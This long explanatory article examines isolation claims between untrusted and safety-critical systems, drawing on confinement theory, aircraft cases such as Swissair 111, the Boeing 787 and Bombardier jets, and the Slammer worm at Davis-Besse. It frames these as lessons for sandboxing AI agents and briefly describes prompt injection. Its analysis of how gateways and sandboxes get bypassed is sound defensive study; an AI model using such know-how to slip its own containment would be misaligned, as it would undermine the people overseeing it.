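# Failures of claimed isolation between untrusted and safety-critical systems, and what they imply for AI agent sandboxes

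## What it means to call two systems isolated

Aircraft, cars, industrial plants and medical devices contain computers that outsiders can reach and computers that can hurt people if they malfunction. An airliner, for example, carries both passenger screens and electronics that help fly it. Makers and operators have often said that the computers outsiders can reach cannot affect the ones on which safety depends. Since 1998, researchers, regulators and investigators have published cases in which that claim was false or is still disputed. The same question now arises with tool-using AI agents, language models that act through software such as a command line, a browser or an email account. An agent may treat text it reads as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection, so developers promise to limit what the agent can access.

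An *isolation claim* is a statement that one system cannot affect another, or can do so only in listed ways. The *untrusted system* is the one that outsiders, or software nobody has vouched for, can reach or influence. The *safety-critical system* is the one whose wrong behaviour can injure people or destroy equipment. Calling a system untrusted means only that nobody can guarantee what will reach it or what it will then send, so a seat-back screen can be untrusted even if its software is good.

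### Three claims under one word

Isolation claims come in three strengths. A *no-connection claim* is that nothing joins the two systems. A *harmless-connection claim* is that a link exists but cannot carry anything dangerous because of how it is built. A *guarded-connection claim* is that the link could carry dangerous things, but a gateway (a device or program between the two networks) blocks them.

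These claims differ in what someone would have to inspect to check them. To check that two systems have no connection, they would inspect the cables, the radios and the habits of the staff. To check that a connection is harmless, they would examine one link closely. Checking a guarded connection is much more work, because it involves examining the gateway's software, its rules, everyone who may change either, and any route around the gateway.

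Engineers use "isolated" for all three. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, reserve "complete isolation" for compartments between which "no flow of information or control is possible". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more loosely. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), written for people who run industrial equipment, describes firewalls as "very flexible isolation devices", although a firewall is a gateway that lets through whatever traffic its rules allow. An engineer who follows the guide can therefore, in good faith, call two networks isolated while they exchange messages.

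Even "air gap", which sounds like the strongest term for isolation, has shifted in meaning. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as an interface where no physical connection exists and data crosses only by hand, for example when a person carries a disk from one computer to another. IBM's *What is an air gap?* adds "logical" and "cloud" air gaps, which it says are less secure than physical ones. *What is Air Gap Security?*, from the security company Huntress, extends the term to networks behind firewalls that keep "some connectivity". The entry *logical perimeter* in a glossary from NIST, a US government agency, describes the air gap as the point where a person reviews a system's output before it goes further.

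Specialists have also argued over the wording. In October 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry group that sets rules for the certificates behind secure websites, discussed definitions that would also rule out wireless links. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) replied that nobody should be able to overcome a real air gap without leaving physical evidence, such as a cable where none should be. The worry was that readers would think a system had "no wireless connection" if software had switched off its radio. The wording can also change over the life of a single product, as it did for Boeing's 787 airliner.

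### The parts that join and divide systems

The same few parts and arrangements recur in every industry.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The absence of any network connection between two systems | A home computer that never goes online; its owner brings photographs to it on a memory stick |
| Network segmentation | Dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them | A café's customers and its tills share one broadband line, but customers' phones cannot reach the tills |
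| Data bus | Shared wiring over which several electronic units exchange messages | An old party telephone line, on which several households could hear each other and speak |
| Gateway | A device or program that joins two networks and decides what may pass | A receptionist who accepts parcels at the door and sends up only those with a staff member's name |
| One-way link (data diode) | A connection that lets data physically travel in only one direction | A kitchen radio, which receives broadcasts and has no transmitter |
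| Sandbox | A restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact | Code on a web page, which can draw in its own browser tab but cannot open the visitor's files |
| Privilege separation | Splitting a program so that the part handling untrusted input lacks the power to do serious harm | A pharmacy where the counter assistant takes prescriptions and only the pharmacist can open the locked cabinet |
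| Bridging component | Any part that both sides can reach, whether or not anyone meant it to join them | A printer that two firms on the same floor both use |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate industrial controller whose only job is to shut a process down when it becomes dangerous | The cut-out in a water heater, which works even if the thermostat sticks |

Claims that a connection is harmless usually rest on the link being one-way, but the protection depends on which way data can flow. NIST notes that a one-way link between the upper and lower layers of a plant's network may protect the machinery in the lower layers from problems in the upper ones. That works if data can only travel upwards. If data can only travel downwards, the link stops secrets from leaking out but still lets commands reach the machinery.

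A sandbox is a kind of guarded connection, although the word suggests a sealed box. NIST's *Sandbox* defines it as a controlled environment that leaves an application "an essential set of computer permissions". MITRE's *Sandboxing*, which advises makers of embedded devices, likewise describes "filtered and managed access" to the machine's resources. Whatever filters that access can have flaws.

### What computer scientists worked out between 1973 and 2003

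The theory began with a problem of secrecy. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to keep it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program could write to a file that the owner reads later, which Lampson called a storage channel. It could hide a few bits in the bill for its services, which he called a legitimate channel. It could also vary its processor use in a pattern that another program on the same machine could detect as changes in speed. He called routes of this last kind covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all".

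A program would be confined if it kept no memory between runs and called no other program. Lampson thought the ban on calls "quite impractical", because even reading a file or taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor, the program that runs the machine. The workable rule is that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The supervisor then has to be trusted, and someone has to list and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to find them all in a system "of even moderate complexity".

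Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert channels would slow the machine unreasonably. Covert channels also do not show up as defects. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is functioning properly.

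Lampson was concerned with data getting out of a system, whereas the maker of a brake needs to keep outside influence from getting in. Much of the literature on covert leaks is only weakly relevant to preventing injury, because a leak needs a receiver that watches for a pattern, which a brake controller does not do. Shared resources still matter for safety, because a program that hogs a processor or a data bus can delay a controller that has to act on time, and it needs no secret code to do so.

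Saltzer and Schroeder considered how to design the barrier, which they pictured as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a guarded door. The best known of their eight design principles is *least privilege*, which means that every program and user should have only the powers the job requires. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, including during "initialization, recovery, shutdown, and maintenance". *Least common mechanism* means minimising whatever several users share, because each shared part is a possible path between them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

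They also explained why improper paths survive for so long. Users who are wrongly locked out complain within the day, but nobody reports a mistake that opens an improper path, because people in normal use do not try such paths. They call security a negative requirement (nothing unauthorised may happen), and years of trouble-free service are weak evidence that a system meets it.

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the most exact account of a guarded connection. Its example is a device that encrypts messages between a computer and a network. A "red" part handles readable text from the computer, a "black" part connects to the network, and the encryption unit sits between them. Red and black must also exchange addressing information that has to stay readable, so a second line bypasses the encryption. A small program called the censor checks that whatever uses this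 line looks like addressing and not like the user's text. Red and black are therefore connected, but Rushby argued that the important requirement is that they have no channels between them "other than those explicitly provided".

Rushby would ideally put each part in its own box, connected to the others only by the listed wires. Where that is too expensive, a *separation kernel*, a small program at the base of a single computer, gives each part an environment indistinguishable from its own box. To check the kernel, an analyst cuts the permitted wires on paper. If parts A and B communicate through a shared object X, the analyst gives A a private copy X1 and B a private copy X2, and tries to prove that A and B cannot influence each other. If the proof succeeds, X was the only channel between them.

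The working example was a British kernel of about 5,000 machine words, small enough to examine closely. Its designers banned direct memory access, a common hardware feature that lets devices read and write memory without the usual checks. Allowing it would have left a bridging component underneath the whole scheme, and inspecting the software alone would not have removed it.

Privilege separation brought the idea to software used by millions of people. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote computers. Previously, the part of OpenSSH that handled connections from unknown users had full control of the machine, so one programming error could give an attacker the same control. Provos and colleagues split the program in two. An unprivileged process handles all network traffic and cannot read the machine's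 files until the user has logged in. When it needs an operation that requires privileges, it sends a request to a small privileged process, the monitor, which has a list of the requests allowed at that stage and shuts down if it receives any other.

The requests are narrow. For example, the unprivileged process can obtain a digital signature but never the secret key that produces signatures. Provos and colleagues report that the split confined the effects of the known flaws in earlier versions, including some that nobody had discovered when they wrote the code. That is good evidence for the method, but they note that anyone who has captured the unprivileged process can still attack the interface between the two processes.

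### One claim worked through as a graph

This example uses an imaginary office building with a lift. U is a touchscreen in the lobby, where visitors call the lift and report faults. B is the building's server, which stores the reports. G is a gateway that accepts requests to send the car to a numbered floor and discards everything else. S is the lift controller, which runs the motor and the doors. D is the floor display inside the car. M is a computer at the lift company that downloads the fault reports. An arrow from one letter to another means that something can travel from the first part to the second, which will store it or act on it.

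```
U ---> B ---> G ---> S ---> D
       |             ^
       v             :
       M . . . . . . :   (maintenance link, added later)
```

The isolation claim is that *there is no path from U to S except through G*. We can test it by removing G and following the arrows from U. If we leave out the dotted line for now, the arrows lead to B, then to M, and stop, so the claim holds.

A year later the lift company wants to adjust the door timing without sending an engineer, so it adds the link from M to S. With G erased again, the arrows run from U to B to M to S, and the claim is false. No part has malfunctioned, and testing each part on its own would find nothing wrong. The touchscreen sends fault reports, the server stores them, the company's computer fetches reports and sends settings, and the gateway still discards everything it should. M has become a bridging component, although the people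 who installed the link thought of it as a convenience for door timing. Saltzer and Schroeder had this kind of case in mind when they put maintenance on the list of things to check.

A path in the graph does not prove that harm can travel along it. If M only displays the reports, and an engineer reads them and types in the settings, then harm could get from the lobby to the motor only through a flaw in M's software or a gullible engineer. But the new arrow does mean that somebody has to examine M, which the old claim had made unnecessary. The graph can also omit real paths, which is more dangerous, because it contains only the arrows that somebody knew about. Arrows include physical transfers, such as carrying Shirey's disk across the room.

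Suppose instead that there is no maintenance link, but G reads its list of permitted messages from a file on B, where the building's staff can easily edit it, and U can alter files on B. Every route from U to S still runs through G, so the claim is literally true. But it protects nobody, because whoever controls the touchscreen can rewrite the list and then send S any message they like. The claim needs a further condition: *U cannot change G's program or its rules, directly or through any other part*.

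Saltzer and Schroeder make the same point with the example of a user named O'Hara, who might gain access to a file. An analyst has to ask whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he can change the rule about access, then whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. In the simplest machine they describe, the supervisor keeps the table of permissions inside itself, out of reach of the programs the table restricts.

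Finally, suppose that G is sound, nothing bypasses it and nobody can rewrite it. Visitors can still send the one message it accepts over and over, and keep the lift from serving anyone. Rushby treated this kind of obstruction as a reliability problem rather than a security problem, and Provos and colleagues placed it outside their scope. Those choices were reasonable for an encryption device and a login program, but they are less reasonable for a controller that has to act within a fraction of a second. A proof of separation in Rushby's sense may therefore not cover the failure that a safety engineer cares about.

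### Why counting faults is not enough

Safety engineers have their own methods for showing that a dangerous combination of events is very unlikely. Suppose a lift has two brakes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both brakes fail in the same year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. A *fault tree* extends this arithmetic to a whole machine. It starts from the accident and branches back to the failures that could cause it, alone or together.

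Fault trees can also be used to analyze deliberate harm. Shirey describes the attack tree, which maps the ways an attacker could reach a goal, as a special case of the fault tree. However, the probabilities calculated for accidental failures do not apply to attacks. Shirey's glossary describes an attack as "an intentional act", and someone who has disabled one brake on purpose will go on to disable the other. If both brakes run the same software with the same flaw, disabling the second takes hardly any extra effort, so multiplying their failure probabilities to get one in a million is no longer valid.

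There may be no sensible number to put in its place. A controller might misbehave on receiving one particular message out of billions. Electrical noise may never produce that message in the machine's lifetime, so the measured failure rate would be zero, but someone who has studied the controller could send it on the first try. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that defeating a well-built protection usually means waiting for a hardware failure or searching for an implementation error, and that how long either takes is very hard to estimate reliably. NIST accordingly tells designers to address "what can happen rather than what is likely to happen".

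Some safety engineering measures still help because they work whatever the cause of a failure. NIST notes that safety may require physical separation where logical separation would otherwise be enough. It also describes fail-safe design, in which equipment falls back to a harmless state when something unexpected happens. But losing a network connection can trigger that fallback, so anyone who can cut the connection can stop the machine. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, also can't safely stop and wait for an engineer the way a lift can.

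## Passenger systems and flight systems on aircraft, 1998 to 2026

The first public case in aviation involved electrical power and no attacker. On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva, caught fire above the cockpit ceiling and crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators later found that the pilots' switch for cutting cabin power did not cut power to the passenger entertainment system.

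### The switch that missed the entertainment system

An airliner distributes electricity through *electrical buses*, shared conductors that each carry power, rather than data, to a group of equipment. On the MD-11, a cabin bus supplied most services in the passenger cabin, and a cockpit switch labelled CABIN BUS turned them all off. Using this switch was the first step on Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*.

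Interactive Flight Technologies (IFT), a company with a background in networked gambling machines, provided the entertainment system and its installation free in return for a share of the gambling revenue. IFT hired Hollingsead International to design and carry out the installation, and Hollingsead hired Santa Barbara Aerospace to certify the work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

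The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)* describes how the system came to be wired so that the cabin bus switch did not turn it off. Hollingsead's early electrical analysis of 28 August 1996 put the system's power units on the cabin bus and mentioned that crews shut this bus down when something goes wrong. Hollingsead then realised that the cabin bus could not power the whole system, so it moved four of the power units to AC Bus 2, one of the aircraft's main buses. It did not consider how the move would affect emergency procedures. A draft from January 1997 still placed the units on the cabin bus in one section and on AC Bus 2 in another.

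On 19 August 1996, before anyone had released an electrical analysis, Santa Barbara Aerospace sent the FAA a letter describing the system as "non-essential, non-required". The company also made the isolation claim in this letter, stating that no failure in the system could affect the aircraft's ability to continue flying and land safely. The FAA asked for two more tests, one on head injuries from the seat trays and one on flammability, and accepted the letter in October. Neither the company nor the FAA noticed that part of the letter described a telephone installation, apparently left over from another job. The company also promised no changes to the pilots' panels, but the later drawings put circuit breakers in the cockpit.

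Under Hollingsead's agreement with IFT, the airline, Swissair, was to define how the system connected to the aircraft's power, but Swissair's specification did not cover this. The investigators found no record that either contractor had specifically asked about it.

Swissair had asked for a lockable master switch in the cabin. IFT, which faced a financial penalty whenever passengers could not use the system, wanted to control it through software and a magnetic card, and nobody installed the switch. At the insistence of Swissair's operations department, the pilots got a small circuit breaker instead. Pulling it stopped the power units from supplying the seats, but the 115-volt cables from the cockpit to the units stayed live unless someone also pulled the larger breakers, whose labels did not show which bus supplied them.

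On the night of the accident, the crew turned off the CABIN BUS switch 13 minutes after they first smelled something odd. The flight data recorder began logging system failures 24 seconds later, and the aircraft hit the water about seven minutes after that.

The investigators established no link between the entertainment system's misplaced connection to the aircraft's power and the start or spread of the fire. They thought the fire most likely began with an electrical arc, a discharge between damaged wires. They found signs of an arc on an entertainment power cable, near where the fire probably started, and considered it likely that this arc was involved in the ignition, but they could not tell whether it came first. A cable on the cabin bus could also have arced, and the fire was already spreading by the time the crew used the switch.

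So the case shows only that an isolation claim about a passenger system was false and that several organisations had missed this. In the investigators' view, the FAA's approval process had not ensured that the certifying company employed people who knew the MD-11 well enough. They also said the federal rule on system safety analysis was too weak to ensure that every added system, whatever its purpose, fitted the aircraft's certified design. Calling the equipment "non-essential" had made matters worse, because that label typically spares a company much of the certification work. The label describes what happens if the equipment stops working, but the danger here was that the equipment kept drawing power.

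The investigators examined 15 other Swissair MD-11s and found that the installers had routed the entertainment wiring differently from one aircraft to the next, so even accurate drawings would not have fully shown how it was installed on a particular aircraft. They could not determine from the documents which route the wiring had taken on the aircraft that crashed. Swissair deactivated and removed the system after the accident.

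### The 787 joins its networks on purpose

Boeing's 787 connected passenger and flight networks by design, whereas the connection on the MD-11 was a by-product of a power shortage. The FAA responded to the 787's design with *special conditions*, which are extra requirements for a particular aircraft whose design the existing rules did not foresee, and published the final version on 2 January 2008.

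The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) divides the 787's networks into three domains. The aircraft control domain contains the flight control and navigation systems. The airline information domain handles the airline's business and administrative work. The passenger information and entertainment domain provides films, information and internet access. The FAA wrote that the design allowed new kinds of passenger connection to "previously isolated data networks", which were connected to systems needed for safe flight. It added that its existing regulations and safety assessment methods did not cover the weaknesses this might create.

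The requirement, a single sentence, is that the design "shall prevent all inadvertent or malicious changes to" the systems and data in the other two domains, and all adverse impacts on them, from anywhere in the passenger domain. The document's title is less strict, referring to "Isolation or Protection" from unauthorised access. In the terms of the previous section, the FAA accepted a guarded connection instead of no connection, but required the guard never to fail.

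Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, objected to the word "all". It read the sentence as allowing no exceptions and argued that nobody could demonstrate compliance over an aircraft's whole life, because threats change quickly. It said that only physical separation, with no network connections and no shared equipment such as satellite links, would meet the requirement. Airbus called this technically and operationally unworkable, since "a minimum of communications is always necessary". It preferred a rule under which a manufacturer would identify the threats, assess the risks and leave some weaknesses in place if the safety risk was acceptable.

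Airbus had a commercial interest in the wording, because the FAA could impose the same terms on Airbus aircraft. But its argument does not depend on that interest. The argument rests on the difficulty Saltzer and Schroeder described with negative requirements, and the word "all" makes that difficulty as great as possible.

The FAA agreed that its wording meant zero but denied that this ruled out a connection. It replied that existing technology let systems share resources without letting unauthorised users interfere with them. It kept the wording and said it had developed detailed criteria for showing that the 787 complied.

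This answers part of the objection, because a shared satellite link does not by itself break the rule if a gateway is in place. Airbus had also asked how anyone could show that a gateway would block *every* harmful message for decades. The FAA responded by referring to its criteria for the 787, but it did not list them in the notice. The public therefore knows what Boeing was required to achieve, but does not know what evidence showed that Boeing had achieved it.

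Airbus also warned that a sound design could fail because of how people use it, for example if passengers got access to the cabin crew's controls. The FAA replied that manufacturers could include operating and maintenance procedures in the design. Airbus also noted that the conditions protected the control domain from the passengers but not from the airline information domain, which might be less trustworthy. The FAA said that other rules, including a separate set of special conditions, covered such connections. Eleven years later, a researcher studying the 787 concentrated on the airline information domain, which sits between the passenger and control domains.

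The Air Line Pilots Association asked for a backup way for the crew to cut off passengers' access, which was a reasonable request after Swissair 111. The FAA said that its conditions allowed such a control, but it preferred to let the manufacturer choose the method of protection, such as having the aircraft disconnect passengers automatically.

### GAO's firewalls and Boeing's "isolated" systems

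In April 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reported on the FAA's cybersecurity. GAO described firewalls as the barrier between cabin users and the cockpit's avionics (flight electronics). Four security experts told GAO that an attacker could get past firewalls, as with any other software. They said someone in the cabin might reach the avionics if the cabin and cockpit shared wiring or a router and used the same networking method.

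The following month, however, Boeing said that entertainment systems on commercial aircraft are isolated from flight and navigation systems. It acknowledged that the entertainment systems receive position data and have communication links, but said that the design keeps them separate from systems that perform critical functions. It added that pilots have more than one navigation system and must approve any change to the flight plan.

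The two accounts are compatible, which is part of the problem with the word "isolated". Boeing used it for connected systems because of how it had designed the connection, while the experts GAO interviewed described how such a design could fail. GAO had not broken into an aircraft, and its experts' warning applied only to aircraft with the shared equipment they described. Boeing did not publish enough detail for an outsider to tell whether a given link was physically one-way or relied on software to block unwanted messages.

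As Boeing points out, pilots are a safeguard against a false flight plan. They help less if their own displays show misleading information, and regulators were already handling a case that raised this concern.

### Bombardier's Global jets

The best documented example of a harmful link between cabin and cockpit comes from business jets and has had little publicity. In July 2015, Transport Canada issued an airworthiness directive, which is a legal order to correct an unsafe condition, for some of the Global aircraft made by the Canadian company Bombardier. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed with *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier, Inc. Airplanes* (2016).

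These aircraft had a network link between the cabin entertainment system and the Information Management System 6000 unit. The regulators determined that the link could affect the aircraft control domain and give the pilots misleading navigational information. The FAA considered that these effects could impair the crew's ability to fly and land safely. The unit thus bridged the entertainment system and the control domain, since both could be affected through it.

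The directive covered an estimated 77 aircraft on the US register. Owners had 15 months to have a mechanic check a connector for certain pins. If the pins were present, the mechanic had to disconnect the link before the aircraft flew again. The FAA estimated that the inspection would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft, and that any disconnection would take another three hours and cost $255. It had no way to determine how many of the 77 aircraft had the link. The FAA received no comments on the proposal.

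The regulators did not mention an attacker or report an incident in flight. They also did not explain whether the misleading information would come from a malicious message, a fault or badly timed ordinary traffic. These omissions matter little to the isolation claim, because the entertainment network should not have been able to affect the pilots' navigation displays in any of those ways. However, the directive does not show that a passenger could have taken over the aircraft.

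Airbus had called physical separation unworkable for a whole airliner, but in the Bombardier repair it took about four hours' work per aircraft, including the inspection. That repair removed only one link on a small aircraft, and it did not require giving up shared satellite communications or every exchange between domains, so Airbus may well have been right about airliners. The repair does show that some connections can be removed, and that it is worth checking whether each one can be before building a filter for it.

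Nine years later, the regulators acted again on the same family of aircraft. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Directive CF-2025-03* (2025) has the subject "Unsecured maintenance ports" and requires owners to fit locking features to certain network interfaces "to prevent unapproved physical accesses". A maintenance port is a socket where a technician connects equipment to an aircraft's systems. The directive does not mention the entertainment system or describe what someone could do through an unlocked port.

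The FAA sent a matching order directly to known US owners in July 2025, without the usual public comment period. In February 2026 it published the order as a rule binding on everyone. The FAA attributed the problem to "discrepancies in the locking features" on the interfaces. The National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) gives a deadline of 4 September 2026 for fitting the locks and a cost of $887 per aircraft.

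Bombardier issued its first instructions for fitting the locks on 20 July 2022, more than four years before the US deadline. The serial number ranges in the 2026 directive include every aircraft covered by the 2016 directive, along with many later ones. An owner could therefore have disconnected the entertainment link in 2016, as ordered, and still have had an unsecured maintenance port.

It is unclear how many US aircraft the new order affects. The National Law Review reports an FAA estimate of 1,313. PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026), an automated summary of the rule, gives the same number and a total cost of $1,164,631, which is exactly 1,313 times $887. (Despite the title, the locks are for physical ports, not Wi-Fi.) But in November 2026 the FAA proposed another directive for jets in the same Global family, on a fault in cockpit display software,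 and counted only 734 on the US register, according to Daleo's *FAA Proposes AD Affecting 734 U.S.-Registered Bombardier Jets* (2026). The display directive may apply to fewer aircraft because it concerns one version of the software, but it also covers older Global models, and a gap of almost 600 is large. It is safer to treat 1,313 as the FAA's estimate of the order's reach than as a count of jets with faulty ports.

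The later directives dealt with a weakness in maintenance access, the same weakness as in the imaginary lift. Locking a port is a modest remedy because it limits who can use the port but not what they can reach through it.

### Three disputed demonstrations

The better-known aviation stories rest on weaker public evidence. The most famous concerns Chris Roberts, an American security researcher. In April 2015 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) questioned him after a flight on which he had joked online about interfering with the aircraft's systems. In a search warrant application that became public in May, an FBI agent wrote that Roberts had said in earlier interviews that he got into entertainment systems 15 to 20 times from 2011 to 2014. The agent wrote that Roberts also said he had commanded an engine to climb on one flight, making the aircraft move sideways.

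Roberts replied that the FBI had taken a remark out of a much longer discussion. He told journalists that he had observed data on aircraft networks during flights but had made an aircraft climb only in a simulation. Boeing made its statement about isolated entertainment systems during this controversy.

The warrant application is good evidence that the agent understood Roberts to have made the claim, but poor evidence that the engine responded. An unexpected change in thrust should leave traces in the aircraft's recorded data, and the crew would probably report it, but nobody has published such a record. No public trial tested the account either. Even if the engine story is false, the entertainment system may have been insecure. Roberts separately made the more modest claim that he had got into that system, and Boeing's reply mostly concerned the systems beyond it.

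The second dispute concerns a Boeing 757 that the US Department of Homeland Security obtained for testing in September 2016. Robert Hickey, who managed the department's aviation security research, told a conference in November 2017 that his team had got into the aircraft's systems within two days. He said they had done so remotely, through radio communications, without help from anyone on board. The details are classified.

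Hickey's account deserves more weight than an anonymous hacker's boast because he led an official test on a real aircraft. But "the aircraft's systems" could mean many things, and Hickey did not publicly say that the team had reached the flight controls. Boeing said it had observed the test and that nobody had hacked the flight control systems. It also denied that the test had revealed a weakness in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft.

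Boeing's first denial is compatible with Hickey's account. The second is harder to reconcile with it, unless Boeing defined weakness narrowly or attributed the result to the test conditions. The classified report would presumably settle this. Both parties are informed, but the public can't check either's statements without it. The test also used a way in from outside the aircraft, so even a full confirmation would provide little evidence about whether passengers' screens are separate from the flight systems.

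In 2018 Ruben Santamarta, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found software for the 787 on a Boeing server that was open to the internet. He analysed the code for a system that serves the crew and maintenance staff, and presented his results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2019. He reported several programming flaws and argued that they might let an attacker move from a less trusted network towards the one carrying safety-critical systems. Airbus had asked about the area between these networks in 2007. Santamarta had no 787 to test this on and said he could not determine whether an attack would reach the safety-critical network.

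Boeing said that IOActive's scenarios could not affect any critical system. It objected that IOActive had examined one part of the network without access to the rest, and said that its own engineers had tried to exploit the flaws on an actual 787 and failed. Honeywell, which supplied the software, also ran tests and reported no threat to flight safety. The FAA said it was satisfied with the assessment.

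Santamarta could show the flawed code, but Boeing could test the whole aircraft, including barriers that do not appear in the code he had. A failed attack by Boeing's engineers is stronger evidence than a diagram of what an attacker might do. However, Boeing had the most to lose and did not publish its tests in a form others could repeat. A cautious reader can accept that Santamarta found flaws but did not show a route to the flight controls, without deciding how good Boeing's remaining barriers are.

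### Connected, flawed or reached

Much of the confusion over these cases comes from failing to distinguish between a connection between networks, a flaw in a component, and an attacker's ability to affect the flight controls. Connected networks may have no known flaws, and a flaw in one component may not give an attacker access to anything else. To affect the flight controls, an attacker needs a route all the way to them and a message they will act on.

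| Case | Are the networks connected? | Is there a flaw in a component? | Did anyone reach the flight controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 special conditions, 2008 | Yes, by design, according to the FAA | The FAA warned of possible weaknesses and named none | No claim that anyone did |
| Bombardier entertainment link, 2016 | Yes, on aircraft fitted with the link | Yes, the link could affect the control domain | Not reported; the stated danger was misleading navigation data |
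| Roberts, 2015 | Disputed | Roberts said he had entered entertainment systems | Alleged in an FBI document, disputed by Roberts, with no public proof |
| Homeland Security's 757 test, 2016 | The test team reported getting in by radio | Classified; Boeing denied any | Boeing said no; the team did not publicly claim it |
| Santamarta's 787 study, 2019 | Yes, as the FAA had already said | Santamarta reported several; Boeing said they were not exploitable | No |

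Regulators' statements publicly establish the first column for both the 787 and the Bombardier jets. A dangerous defect is established for the Bombardier jets, which two regulators ordered to be repaired. Santamarta has good evidence that the 787 code contained programming errors, but their importance is disputed. There is no public proof that anyone has reached an airliner's flight controls from a passenger system, and GAO reported in 2020 that it knew of no successful cyberattack on an aircraft's avionics.

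The absence of known attacks after decades of connected aircraft is only somewhat reassuring. Few people have both the skill and the opportunity to try one, those who test with permission often cannot publish, and an airline has little reason to announce a near miss. Still, people who cite the Roberts story as a proven hijacking overstate what happened.

An aircraft can also be endangered without anyone reaching its flight controls. In the Bombardier case, the fear was that pilots would act on false information while every control worked as intended. A manufacturer may therefore be right that nobody can reach the flight controls and still have left this route open.

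### The rules in 2026

The FAA still deals with connected aircraft largely by issuing special conditions one design at a time. PolicyRisk's *FAA Issues Cyber-Security Rules for Vintage Boeing 757s* (2026) describes a set issued in June 2026 for older Boeing 757-200s that Honeywell is refitting with systems that connect to outside networks. Another set that month covered Honeywell's changes to the Dassault Falcon 900EX, a business jet, and requires isolation or security protection against unauthorised sources inside the aircraft, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026). The FAA has thus kept the choice between isolation and protection that it gave for the 787, along with the requirement that the design prevent inadvertent or malicious changes.

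Refits raise the same difficulty as the Swissair installation. Engineers who designed a 757 decades ago could assume that certain connections did not exist, and a company that adds them later has to find every part of the design that relied on that assumption. The special conditions at least make someone responsible for checking this.

In August 2024 the FAA proposed replacing this case-by-case practice with a general rule on information security for large aircraft, engines and propellers. Manufacturers would have to identify and assess the security risks from deliberate electronic interference, and reduce them as necessary. Airbus had suggested a similar requirement in 2007, but the FAA rejected its wording as not specific enough. Manufacturers can more easily meet such a rule honestly than a ban on all adverse effects, but it depends more on the judgement of whoever decides that a remaining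 risk is acceptable.

The proposal was still not binding in mid-2026. On 1 June, Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows US security regulation, reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final version to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major rules. It also said that the special conditions announced that day were less extensive than the proposed rule.

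GAO has become more positive about certification. In October 2020 it criticised the FAA for not ranking the cybersecurity risks to avionics against its other oversight priorities and for lacking a dedicated training programme. It also found that the FAA had no guidance on independent security testing and did not include periodic testing in its monitoring of aircraft already in service. In July 2026, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) concluded that the FAA's "current and proposed" processes for certifying aircraft and authorising ground systems align with all the key practices GAO had identified for reducing cybersecurity risks.

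However, GAO found that the FAA had fully carried out only three of seven objectives for protecting its own networks and systems, and that only one of the seven FAA bodies responsible for the strategy had shown that it was doing the required monitoring. GAO made four of its five recommendations to the FAA, but did not ask it to change how it certifies aircraft.

GAO reached its favourable finding by comparing the FAA's strategy and procedures with a list of good practices and by interviewing officials and people in the industry. This method can show whether the FAA asks manufacturers the right questions, but not whether a particular gateway works. The finding also describes the process as "proposed", and a process doesn't protect anyone until the FAA adopts it. Certification mostly examines a design before it enters service, but the Bombardier jets were already flying when regulators ordered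 owners to disconnect the entertainment link and, years later, to lock the ports.

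## Plant control networks thought to be cut off, 2003 to 2013

Industrial plants, like aircraft, gain new connections long after their original design is approved. On 25 January 2003, Slammer, a computer worm that spreads without human help, got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio and disabled two monitoring systems for hours. Staff had believed that a firewall protected the network, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003), a repost of an article from the news site SecurityFocus. The firewall would have stopped the worm, but a consultant's line bypassed it.

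### The consultant's line at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, which operated the plant, had linked the plant's network to its office network. A firewall between the office network and the outside world had a rule that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) explains how the worm got in anyway. A consultant who supplied software for one of the company's servers had a T1 line, a high-speed leased connection, which joined the office network inside the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm, travelled down the line to FirstEnergy's office network and spread from there to the plant.

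The line was a bridging component. Until FirstEnergy installed a firewall between the office and plant networks after the incident, the plant's only barrier was at the outer edge of the office network.

Slammer sent out so many copies of itself that the site's computers could no longer communicate with each other. It did not send commands to any equipment. The slowdown began in the morning. By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which shows the readings most important to the reactor's safety, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 p.m. they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes, leaving them without either system for almost four and a half hours.

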